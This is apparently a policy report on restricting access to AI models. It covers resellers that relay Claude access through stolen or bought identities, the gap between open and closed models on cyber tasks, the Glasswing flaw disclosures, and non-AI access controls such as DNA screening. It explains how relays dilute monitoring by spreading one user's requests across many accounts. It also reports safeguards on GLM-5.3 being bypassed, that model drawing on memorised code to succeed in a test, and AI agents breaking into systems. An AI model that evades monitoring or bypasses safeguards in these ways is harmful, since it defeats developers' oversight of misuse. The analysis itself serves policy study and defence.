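In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen customer credentials for its Azure OpenAI Service to produce content that its rules forbid. That December, it sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said that some members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139, made the tools, others adapted and sold them, and customers used them to create images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft said it had also identified two members in the United States but did not name them because of possible criminal investigations.

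Checks at sign-up could not have stopped the group, since the accounts belonged to real customers. But Microsoft was better placed than a developer facing a relay, because those customers also wanted the abuse to stop and could identify their own requests.

Microsoft revoked the group's access when it found the abuse, but took about five more months to sue and seven to name anyone. The lawsuit reached people who would have looked for another account if Microsoft had only closed theirs. After the seizure, Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed one another. A developer could hardly sue over each of 80,000 relays, and a Virginia court's judgment has little effect on an operator in a country that will not enforce it.

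Microsoft did not publish the number of users or images involved. The case shows that people paid for access to someone else's account, but not how large that trade was.

### What a relay hides from the developer

When a relay forwards a request to Claude, it hides who wrote the request, but the model still runs on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, and Anthropic's filters can still block the request. Qian therefore overstates the problem in writing that American developers do not control how the model is run for people behind a relay.

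| Control | When the user connects directly | When the user is behind a relay |
|---|---|---|
| Regional limit | Tests the user's location | Tests the relay's location |
| Ownership limit | Applies to the user's company | Applies to whoever holds the account |
| Identity check | Identifies the user | Identifies somebody who may never use the model |
| Filter on a single request | Reads the text | Reads the same text |
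| Monitoring over time | Follows one person's requests | Follows a mixture of many people's requests |
| Ban | Removes the user, at least for a while | Removes one of the relay's accounts |

Suppose a relay spreads the requests of 500 customers evenly over 50 accounts, and one customer sends 100 requests in a week that each set off an alarm. If he had connected directly, the developer would have seen 100 alarms on one account. Through the relay, it sees only two alarms on each account, mixed with the requests of 499 other customers, and two a week are too few to distinguish him from a careful security engineer.

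The developer may link the 50 accounts, as Anthropic linked the accounts it accused of distillation. It then knows it has found a relay, but not which of the 500 customers sent the suspicious requests. It can close all 50 accounts, which cuts off every customer until the relay finds new ones. The relay's operator could probably identify the customer from its records, but an operator that is breaking the developer's rules has little reason to help.

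A company gateway such as PayPal's hides individual users, as a relay does, but PayPal has a contract to protect and can answer questions. For relays, Team Cymru took the next best step and sent the addresses it found to the affected developers, who can look for traffic from them.

Relays weaken misuse detection most when an attack is spread over many requests. Qian notes that a terrorist could use the same services as a programmer who only wants cheap help with code, though she gives no case of this happening. That possibility is a reason for concern about relays in general, and for developers to rely more on filters against the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons, because filters don't depend on identifying the user.

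### Do strict limits create the market?

Qian argues that each barrier to access creates a business for people who can help others get past it, as China's own internet censorship did for sellers of software that bypasses it. The forum post *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* calls the relay market "the natural endgame" of bans on China.

The geography of the market gives this view some support. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, writes that the trade in cut-price access seems to be mostly Chinese. If people used relays only to save money, the trade should be just as common in India, where Anthropic does sell Claude and many programmers would welcome an 86% discount. The regional limits probably explain much of the difference between the two countries.

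Lifting the limits would not end the trade, however. Anthropic's official price would still be about seven times the relay's, because the relay's discount comes from fraud and would outlast the ban. The customers most likely to switch would be companies that need reliable service and can pay for it, including some that Anthropic excluded in September 2025. Anthropic would be able to see what they did with Claude, but it would also be serving businesses that it thinks the Chinese state can command. The choice depends on whether Anthropic worries more about being unable to see how these companies use Claude or about serving them, and the relay figures don't settle that.

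The market also affects Chinese developers, who have to compete at home with American models sold at heavily reduced prices. According to the same forum post, the more reputable relays sell Claude Opus 4.8 for about $7.50 per million output tokens, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs $4.20. In May Qian judged that Beijing was not especially motivated to stop the trade. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays because it feared privacy breaches and illicit trading in data. Its concerns involve the same records that Qian thinks may be worth more to relay operators than the fees.

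### People whose identities the market uses

A relay needs accounts, and identity checks mean that some of them require a real person's name and face. Qian reports that suppliers recruit people in lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to provide these. Her evidence is again informal conversations and desk research, but she points to a precedent in the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, which identified its users by iris scans. Traders sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each.

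A person can replace a stolen password but not their face. Qian warns that someone with these images can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes (convincing fake pictures or videos of real people). The person pictured may then face the debt or the police inquiry, possibly in a country they have never visited. A relay's suppliers also harm other people when they use stolen payment cards, and Qian thinks the account trade supports spam, phishing and loan fraud too.

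Anthropic limits what Persona may do with the documents of people who verify their own accounts, but those limits don't apply to a supplier who has kept a copy. Checking more users would keep out more people who can't or won't provide a real identity. It would also make other people's identities more valuable to the suppliers who sell them.

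## Does restricting access prevent harm or only delay it?

The effect of restricting access to a model depends on what people can get elsewhere, and how soon. Even if Anthropic shut down every relay and never approved the wrong customer, an intruder it turned away could still download another developer's model.

### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the extra harm it makes possible, beyond what people could do without it. In a hypothetical example, a criminal group breaks into 10% of the companies it attacks using tools that anyone can download, and would break into 12% if it could use a restricted model. The restriction therefore prevents two break-ins per hundred targets. If a new open model raises the group's success rate to 12% next month, the restriction no longer prevents any, even though the restricted model is as dangerous as before.

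Judgements about marginal risk therefore go out of date. Toh and Jain note that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them. Open models have improved a great deal since then.

Honest users can switch to an open model too, but it is often harder for them. A bank may have rules against using a Chinese model, while a criminal does not care where a model comes from. Marta's accounting firm would have to rent hardware and learn to run the model.

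### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed models since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

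AISI, the British institute, tested only computer security. Its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap combines two sets of tests. One has 70 tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The other uses simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. The largest published example has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds on them could not necessarily break into a well-guarded company. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

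The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives newer figures, comparing it with closed models on Epoch's index of security skills. An estimate by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, covers offensive tasks and predates GLM-5.3.

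| Source | What it covers | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate security tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Offensive security tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
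| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch's index of security skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is higher than most of AISI's, but the tests differ, so it doesn't show that the gap grew over the summer. All of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train on, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

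On one important skill, however, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had both models try to write working exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, reported more modest results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, a pattern Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In another test, which asked the model to find flaws planted in public code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training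 in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

So the head start that Anthropic gave Glasswing's members in April lasted about 20 weeks judged by exploit-writing, and longer by the other measures. Z.ai also gave defenders a head start. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while letting selected security partners use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

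### What a delay buys

If defenders fix a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each week, *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* of *N* flaws remain after *t* weeks. The table starts with 1,000 flaws and compares Z.ai's two weeks with 17 and 30 weeks, roughly the ends of AISI's range. The last column adds ten newly written flaws a week.

| Length of delay | 5% fixed each week | 1% fixed each week | 5% fixed, 10 new flaws each week |
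|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | about 900 left | about 980 left | about 920 left |
| 17 weeks | about 420 left | about 845 left | about 535 left |
| 30 weeks | about 215 left | about 740 left | about 370 left |

The rate of repair matters more than the length of the delay. Repairing flaws at a rate of 5% for 17 weeks removes more than twice as many as repairing them at 1% for 30 weeks.

But an intruder needs only one way in. Suppose Marta's firm runs software with five of the 1,000 flaws. After 17 weeks at 5% a week, the chance that at least one of the five is still open is 93%, and after 30 weeks it is 70%. Defenders can therefore fix more than half of the flaws while most firms remain about as exposed as before.

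The real situation is probably better than this, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If attackers' models tend to find the same flaws as defenders' models, defenders are fixing the ones that matter most. There is some evidence that they do. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently (Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, 2026).

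A delay can also prevent harm even if nobody uses the time to fix anything. If a tool would lead to 20 extra break-ins a month, keeping it from criminals for five months prevents 100 break-ins, though the criminals may start in the sixth month. The criticism that restricting access only delays harm is therefore fair mainly when attackers would make up for the delay with more attacks later.

### What defenders did with Glasswing's head start

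Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the time well, fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla had advantages that many others lack, since it owns the code, employs people who know it and can send updates directly to its users.

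Results were poor for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

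Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but its public ledger does not show them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Even if all 217 fixes were for flaws Anthropic had found by May, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of those flaws in 23 weeks. If they had fixed 5% of the remaining flaws each week, they would have fixed 69%.

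VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and Patrick Garrity, who wrote its analysis, has doubted Glasswing's claims since April. His figures come from Anthropic's own records, but those records are incomplete. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs when the ledger showed 202. The ledger also seems to leave out partners' repairs to their own products, since Mozilla's 271 alone would exceed its total. Even 1,000 repairs would leave the rate far below 5% a week.

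By September Anthropic had passed on fewer than one in ten findings to the maintainers who could fix them, because people had to check each one first. The checks were sensible because maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports, but they used up much of the head start. In November the ledger listed 1,670 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. Garrity attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. If so, attackers could have found some of those flaws too.

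A published repair can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment that used GLM-5.3 to develop exploits from Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster therefore makes users safer only if updates also reach them faster.

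### Whether older models would have done

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says some older models can find many of the same bugs, but more slowly and possibly less well. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

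Firefox offers the nearest thing to a comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found 22 flaws in February, and Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 about two months later. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 again with the new techniques to separate the two effects.

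Public models help people who can repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, business customers used it with the public Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That is many times the number of open-source repairs in May, even though Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos. A shortage of people to check and repair flaws seems to have held defenders back more than lack of access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, which fits this explanation.

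The evidence for restricting exploit-writing is better. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent patches for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows, and it built eight working exploits from each set. Public Claude models with their safeguards turned off could build some exploits, but fewer. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed in any. An attacker in April would have gained much more from Mythos's exploits than from its lists of flaws. This supports Anthropic's later decision to let the public Fable 5.1 look for flaws but not write exploits.

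### Evidence that hosted controls stop attacks

Developers publish reports on the misuse they detect and the accounts they close. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September and closed the accounts over about ten days. The case is good evidence that a developer can detect and end an attack carried out through its own service, but also evidence that the safeguards failed to stop the attack from starting.

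Such reports cannot show how much harm the bans prevented. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 intruders. If they all give up, the bans stop 1,000 people, but if 900 download GLM-5.3 the same week, the bans stop 100 and delay the rest by an afternoon. The developer reports 1,000 bans in both cases. It also cannot count the intruders it missed, or those who never opened an account because they expected to be caught. The number of bans could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of prevention.

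Companies that investigate break-ins report that attackers are using capable models. In November, Google and its security firm Mandiant described intruders who let AI agents carry out whole stages of real attacks (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). In at least one operation, AI turned a new software patch into a working attack without human help. If those agents ran on a hosted model, its safeguards failed. If they ran on an open model, restrictions on hosted models may have driven the attackers to it or had no effect on them.

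Records of attacks are hard to interpret for a similar reason. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as Garrity concludes, or that its programme found flaws and had them fixed before attackers noticed. Attackers exploit few flaws in any case. Hackaday puts the year's total at roughly 95,000, of which about 200 are on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited.

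Researchers have no comparison group of similar attackers facing similar targets without the restriction, and they cannot assign criminals to groups at random. They could compare attacks before and after the release of a model such as GLM-5.3, but defenders got better tools in the same months, and Microsoft alone fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026. Claims that hosted controls have prevented a particular amount of harm therefore rest on reasoning about what attackers would otherwise have done.

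### When delay is worth having

A delay is most valuable when the restricted model does something attackers cannot yet do by other means, and when the people with access can use the time. Both conditions held for Firefox in April, when no open model was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits and Mozilla could repair its own browser. A developer can help people use the time by paying for reviewers and maintainers, which may do more good than giving the model to another fifty organisations.

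The case for restricting a model weakens once an open model catches up. GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. From about the end of August, an intruder with rented chips could use that model, while a small firm like Marta's could not apply for Mythos itself until 6 October. For about five weeks, the restriction did little to stop intruders and kept a useful tool from her.

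She could have rented chips and run GLM-5.3 as well. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same AI systems can fend off millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face employs experts in running models, so its experience is weak evidence of what a hospital or an accounting firm could do.

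None of these figures applies directly to biology. AISI warns that its tests cannot support conclusions about other skills, and a laboratory cannot supply the public with a remedy for a virus within 17 weeks. A delay would give governments some time to stock medicines or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Its main value, though, would be the months without an attack. Since a single attack could kill a great many people, even a few months could justify refusing many legitimate requests.

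## What does controlled access to dangerous technology outside AI show?

Other industries have also tried to sell something useful while keeping it from people who would misuse it. Companies that make custom DNA check orders for genes that could help someone build a pathogen. The US government can restrict commercial satellite pictures and vets scientists who work with anthrax. In the 1990s it also limited exports of strong encryption. Until 2025, American pharmacists were supposed to dispense the schizophrenia drug clozapine only to patients with recent blood tests. These five cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't show how often such controls work, but most have a much longer record than anything in AI.

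### DNA made to order

Shevlane compares structured access to the trade in synthetic DNA. A customer types a genetic sequence into a website, and a company makes the molecule and mails it. The price per base pair, the unit of DNA length, has fallen from about $25 in 1999 to under $0.15 today, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Most customers want the DNA for ordinary research. But in 2002 scientists in New York State used synthetic DNA to build a working poliovirus without starting from a live virus, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

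A careful DNA supplier checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. They can spot a fake company fairly easily, but a dishonest employee of a real university is much harder to detect.

Gene synthesis companies began checking orders before any law required it. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian*, using a made-up company name and the address of a London house, obtained a short piece of the smallpox genome. Scientists had helped him choose a piece that would pose as little danger as possible. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks, but it relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper check with no human review.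 Critics thought it weaker than what many companies already did, and the two withdrew it within months. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

Human review is the expensive part, and an hour of a specialist's time can cost as much as a short gene sells for. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the consortium "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He complains that companies that skip the checks may win the order.

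The published tests are discouraging. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* describes a test in which researchers, with the knowledge of law enforcement, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome from 38 suppliers. The pieces were legal to sell, but the researchers designed the orders so that a supplier following the US guidance of the time would notice them. Of the 25 suppliers outside the consortium, 24 shipped. Press accounts in 2024 gave a total of 36 out of 38, which would mean that 12 of the 13 members shipped too. Kevin Esvelt, whose MIT group ran the test, campaigns for stricter screening, and suppliers may have improved since, but the test held them to a standard the industry already claimed to meet.

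### From guidance to a federal rule

In December 2006, an advisory board told the US government to tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids. The White House science office (OSTP) did so more than 17 years later, in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under an executive order on AI. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers to federally funded researchers were to screen sequences of 200 or more units from 26 April 2025, and of 50 or more from October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

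The new U.S. policy on DNA screening is stricter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers who take federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 units or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers and the software instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

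It does not cover private money, which pays for an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States. A supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises an article in *Science* in which American biosecurity experts listed other weaknesses. Drew Endy of Stanford pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to all suppliers. One of them, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require checks on orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Major American suppliers support such a law because it would also bind their cheaper competitors.

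The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, according to an estimate in Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), so foreign suppliers that want American customers have a reason to follow American rules. Suppliers that don't seek American customers lack that incentive. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* reports, for instance, that companies selling within India have no duty to screen.

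### When the customer owns the machine

All of this assumes that someone other than the customer makes the DNA, but a laboratory can buy a benchtop synthesiser and make its own. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative projected that these machines would let people with limited laboratory skills make sequences of up to 7,000 base pairs.

Shevlane mentioned calls for manufacturers to build locks into these machines, and the 2026 policy adopts the idea. A new machine sold to a federally funded laboratory must run only jobs authorised by verified screening software, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, though the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), three staff members of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, write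 that they know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, one supplier in ten would miss a dangerous order, and an attacker needs only one such supplier. So they also want the industry to keep the names of weak suppliers secret. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder for customers and the public to put pressure on those suppliers.

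### Pictures from orbit

Under a 1992 law, an American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to photograph the Earth from space. The licence can require the company to temporarily stop collecting or selling pictures of a place, for example during a war. People in the industry call this shutter control. The Commerce Department gives the order at the request of the Defense or State Department.

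The government has also found ways to restrict satellite pictures without using shutter control. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, a Pentagon agency paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to pictures of the country taken by Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. The purchase also avoided a likely court fight with news organisations, which considered shutter control a form of censorship.

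Competition from abroad has weakened these powers. A 1996 law forbids American companies to sell pictures of Israel that are sharper than those available commercially elsewhere. Regulators kept the limit at two metres per pixel for years, then lowered it to 0.4 metres in 2020 because foreign companies were already selling far sharper pictures. The same year, Commerce rewrote its general rules so that an American satellite faces only minimal conditions if foreign companies sell equivalent pictures. Shutter control now applies only to satellites that offer something foreign companies don't. These rules don't bind Chinese companies. In January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on one of them, Spacety, saying its radar images of Ukraine had helped the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

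Ukraine lost access to American satellite pictures in March 2025 without any use of shutter control. Its officials got pictures from the American company Maxar through a programme that the US government pays for and manages. A week after President Trump's public quarrel with President Zelensky in the Oval Office, Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended the Ukrainian accounts. Washington agreed on 11 March to resume sharing intelligence, and the accounts were restored. Ukraine had broken no rule about using the pictures. The US government withdrew them to put pressure on an ally, which was easy because it managed the accounts. France went on supplying intelligence, and Ukraine could also buy radar images from a Finnish company, but neither could immediately replace everything Ukraine had lost.

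### The Select Agent Program

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. Congress responded the next year by regulating transfers of the most dangerous germs and toxins. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to cover possession.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture now run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers more than 60 germs and toxins. The two agencies register and inspect laboratories, and the FBI checks criminal, immigration and other records for each person who will have access. At last count the programme had about 230 registered organisations and roughly 8,000 approved people. It is the only American biosecurity regime with enforceable legal penalties, according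 to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

The worst failures of controlled access have involved people with permission. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed any criminal records check. The US programme that controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins has since added continuing assessments of the behaviour and reliability of people who work with the most dangerous ones.

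In 2015 a private laboratory found that anthrax the army had sent it as dead was alive. The army had been sending out live samples as dead for over a decade, to nearly 200 laboratories. In 2014 the CDC, which inspects other laboratories, may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. In 2017 Congress's audit office criticised the programme because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that the programme regulates.

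The programme's staff also can't inspect a laboratory they don't know about. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that officials have discovered unlicensed laboratories only by accident. In Reedley, California, for example, a local inspector found one after noticing a garden hose running into a building that should have been empty.

Controls also hinder honest researchers. A 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Afterward, scientists published between a fifth and a half as many papers per million dollars of funding. The rules probably explain only part of the drop, because some of the new money went into buildings and training that would support later research.

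### Encryption in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon. Companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, and the department readily approved only weak versions, with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. Netscape therefore made one edition of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker edition in eight days.

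By then the strong version of PGP, a program that encrypts email, was available around the world. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which later distributed it, asked people to confirm that they were in the United States or Canada before downloading, but anyone could lie. Customs investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules did not restrict printed books, so in 1997 his supporters published the source code of a new version on paper, shipped it to Europe and had volunteers scan it back into a computer.

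Foreign companies were also selling encryption that American companies could not export. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. That May, a federal appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, though it later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review. Some reporting requirements and bans on sales to sanctioned countries remain.

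US export controls never kept strong encryption from determined foreigners, but for much of a decade they kept it out of the products that most people outside the United States used. This probably made eavesdropping easier for American intelligence. The harm to security lasted longer than the rules. In 2015, researchers found that about a third of encrypted websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This put many people at risk, including many Americans.

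### Clozapine

Clozapine helps many people whose schizophrenia has not responded to other drugs. It can also stop the body from making enough white blood cells, which leaves a patient open to fatal infections. Eight patients in Finland died this way in 1975. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests. Under a later version of the rules, patients were tested weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and monthly after that.

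From 2015 all manufacturers of clozapine shared one registry, under a type of FDA safety programme called a REMS. Doctors and pharmacies had to certify, patients had to enrol, and pharmacists had to check the registry to confirm that each patient was eligible. When the manufacturers moved to a new system in November 2021, many pharmacists and doctors could not get through to it. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back, so within days the FDA told pharmacists they could dispense it without the system's approval.

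Doctors and families had long complained that the paperwork kept people from treatment. An estimated 4% of Americans with schizophrenia take clozapine, although other drugs fail for roughly a third. The drug's side effects and doctors' reluctance explain some of this gap. In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was unnecessary for safe use. The FDA stopped enforcing it in February 2025 and abolished it that June. The agency still recommends the blood tests, but a missing result no longer stops a patient from getting the drug.

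A 2018 review of published studies found that, of every 10,000 patients, about 90 developed the dangerous blood condition and 1.3 died of it. About 500 in 10,000 people with schizophrenia die by suicide, and clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for reducing suicidal behaviour in these patients. These figures suggest that a rule that kept even a small share of patients off the drug could cause more deaths than it prevented. They do not show that the blood tests were pointless, since testing is presumably one reason so few patients died of the condition.

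### The five compared

| | What is controlled | Who decides | How users are checked | What went wrong | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | Made-to-order sequences, and now the machines | Suppliers; for federally funded work, the government | Software checks the order, then staff check the customer | Most suppliers in a test shipped; the US rule came 15 months late | Binding US rule for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027 |
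| Satellite images | Pictures of particular places and times | Commerce, at the request of Defense or State | Licensed operators; accounts in government programmes | Foreign rivals sold sharper pictures; Ukraine lost access in a political dispute | Strictest for satellites without a foreign equivalent |
| Select agents | Dangerous germs and toxins | CDC and the Department of Agriculture | FBI record checks; laboratory inspections | A suspected insider attack; live anthrax sent out by mistake | In force |
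| Encryption | Exported software | State, later Commerce | Licences; downloaders' own declarations | Copies spread; foreign products filled the gap | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| Clozapine | A prescription drug | FDA | Registry of doctors, pharmacies, patients and blood tests | Patients went without treatment | Abolished in June 2025 |

### What carries over to AI

Control is easiest when customers get only the product and the supplier keeps the means of making it. Satellite companies sell images but keep the satellites, so the US government could cut off Ukraine's access at once. Companies that sell synthetic DNA had the same advantage until laboratories could buy benchtop machines to make their own. These machines give their owners the kind of independence that open weights give, although manufacturers can at least build in locks that are hard to remove. Encryption software ran on customers'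 own computers from the start, and attempts to control it failed.

Anthrax is a partial exception, because anyone with a sample can grow more. The controls have lasted anyway, probably because unauthorised possession is a crime, few people want anthrax, and handling it safely requires a proper laboratory. This suggests that sending a model's weights only to approved recipients might work if the law punished anyone else who held them. But a file is much easier to copy and hide than a bacterial culture.

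Competitors with looser rules undermine careful companies, in AI as in older industries. Those industries offer two opposite answers. The US Commerce Department reserves its strictest powers over satellites for capabilities that foreign companies cannot match. Applied to AI, that principle would have loosened limits on using models to write exploits around the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights became available. American DNA suppliers instead want a law that binds all of them. A national law suits an industry whose largest market is one country, but it would not stop a model developer abroad from publishing its weights.

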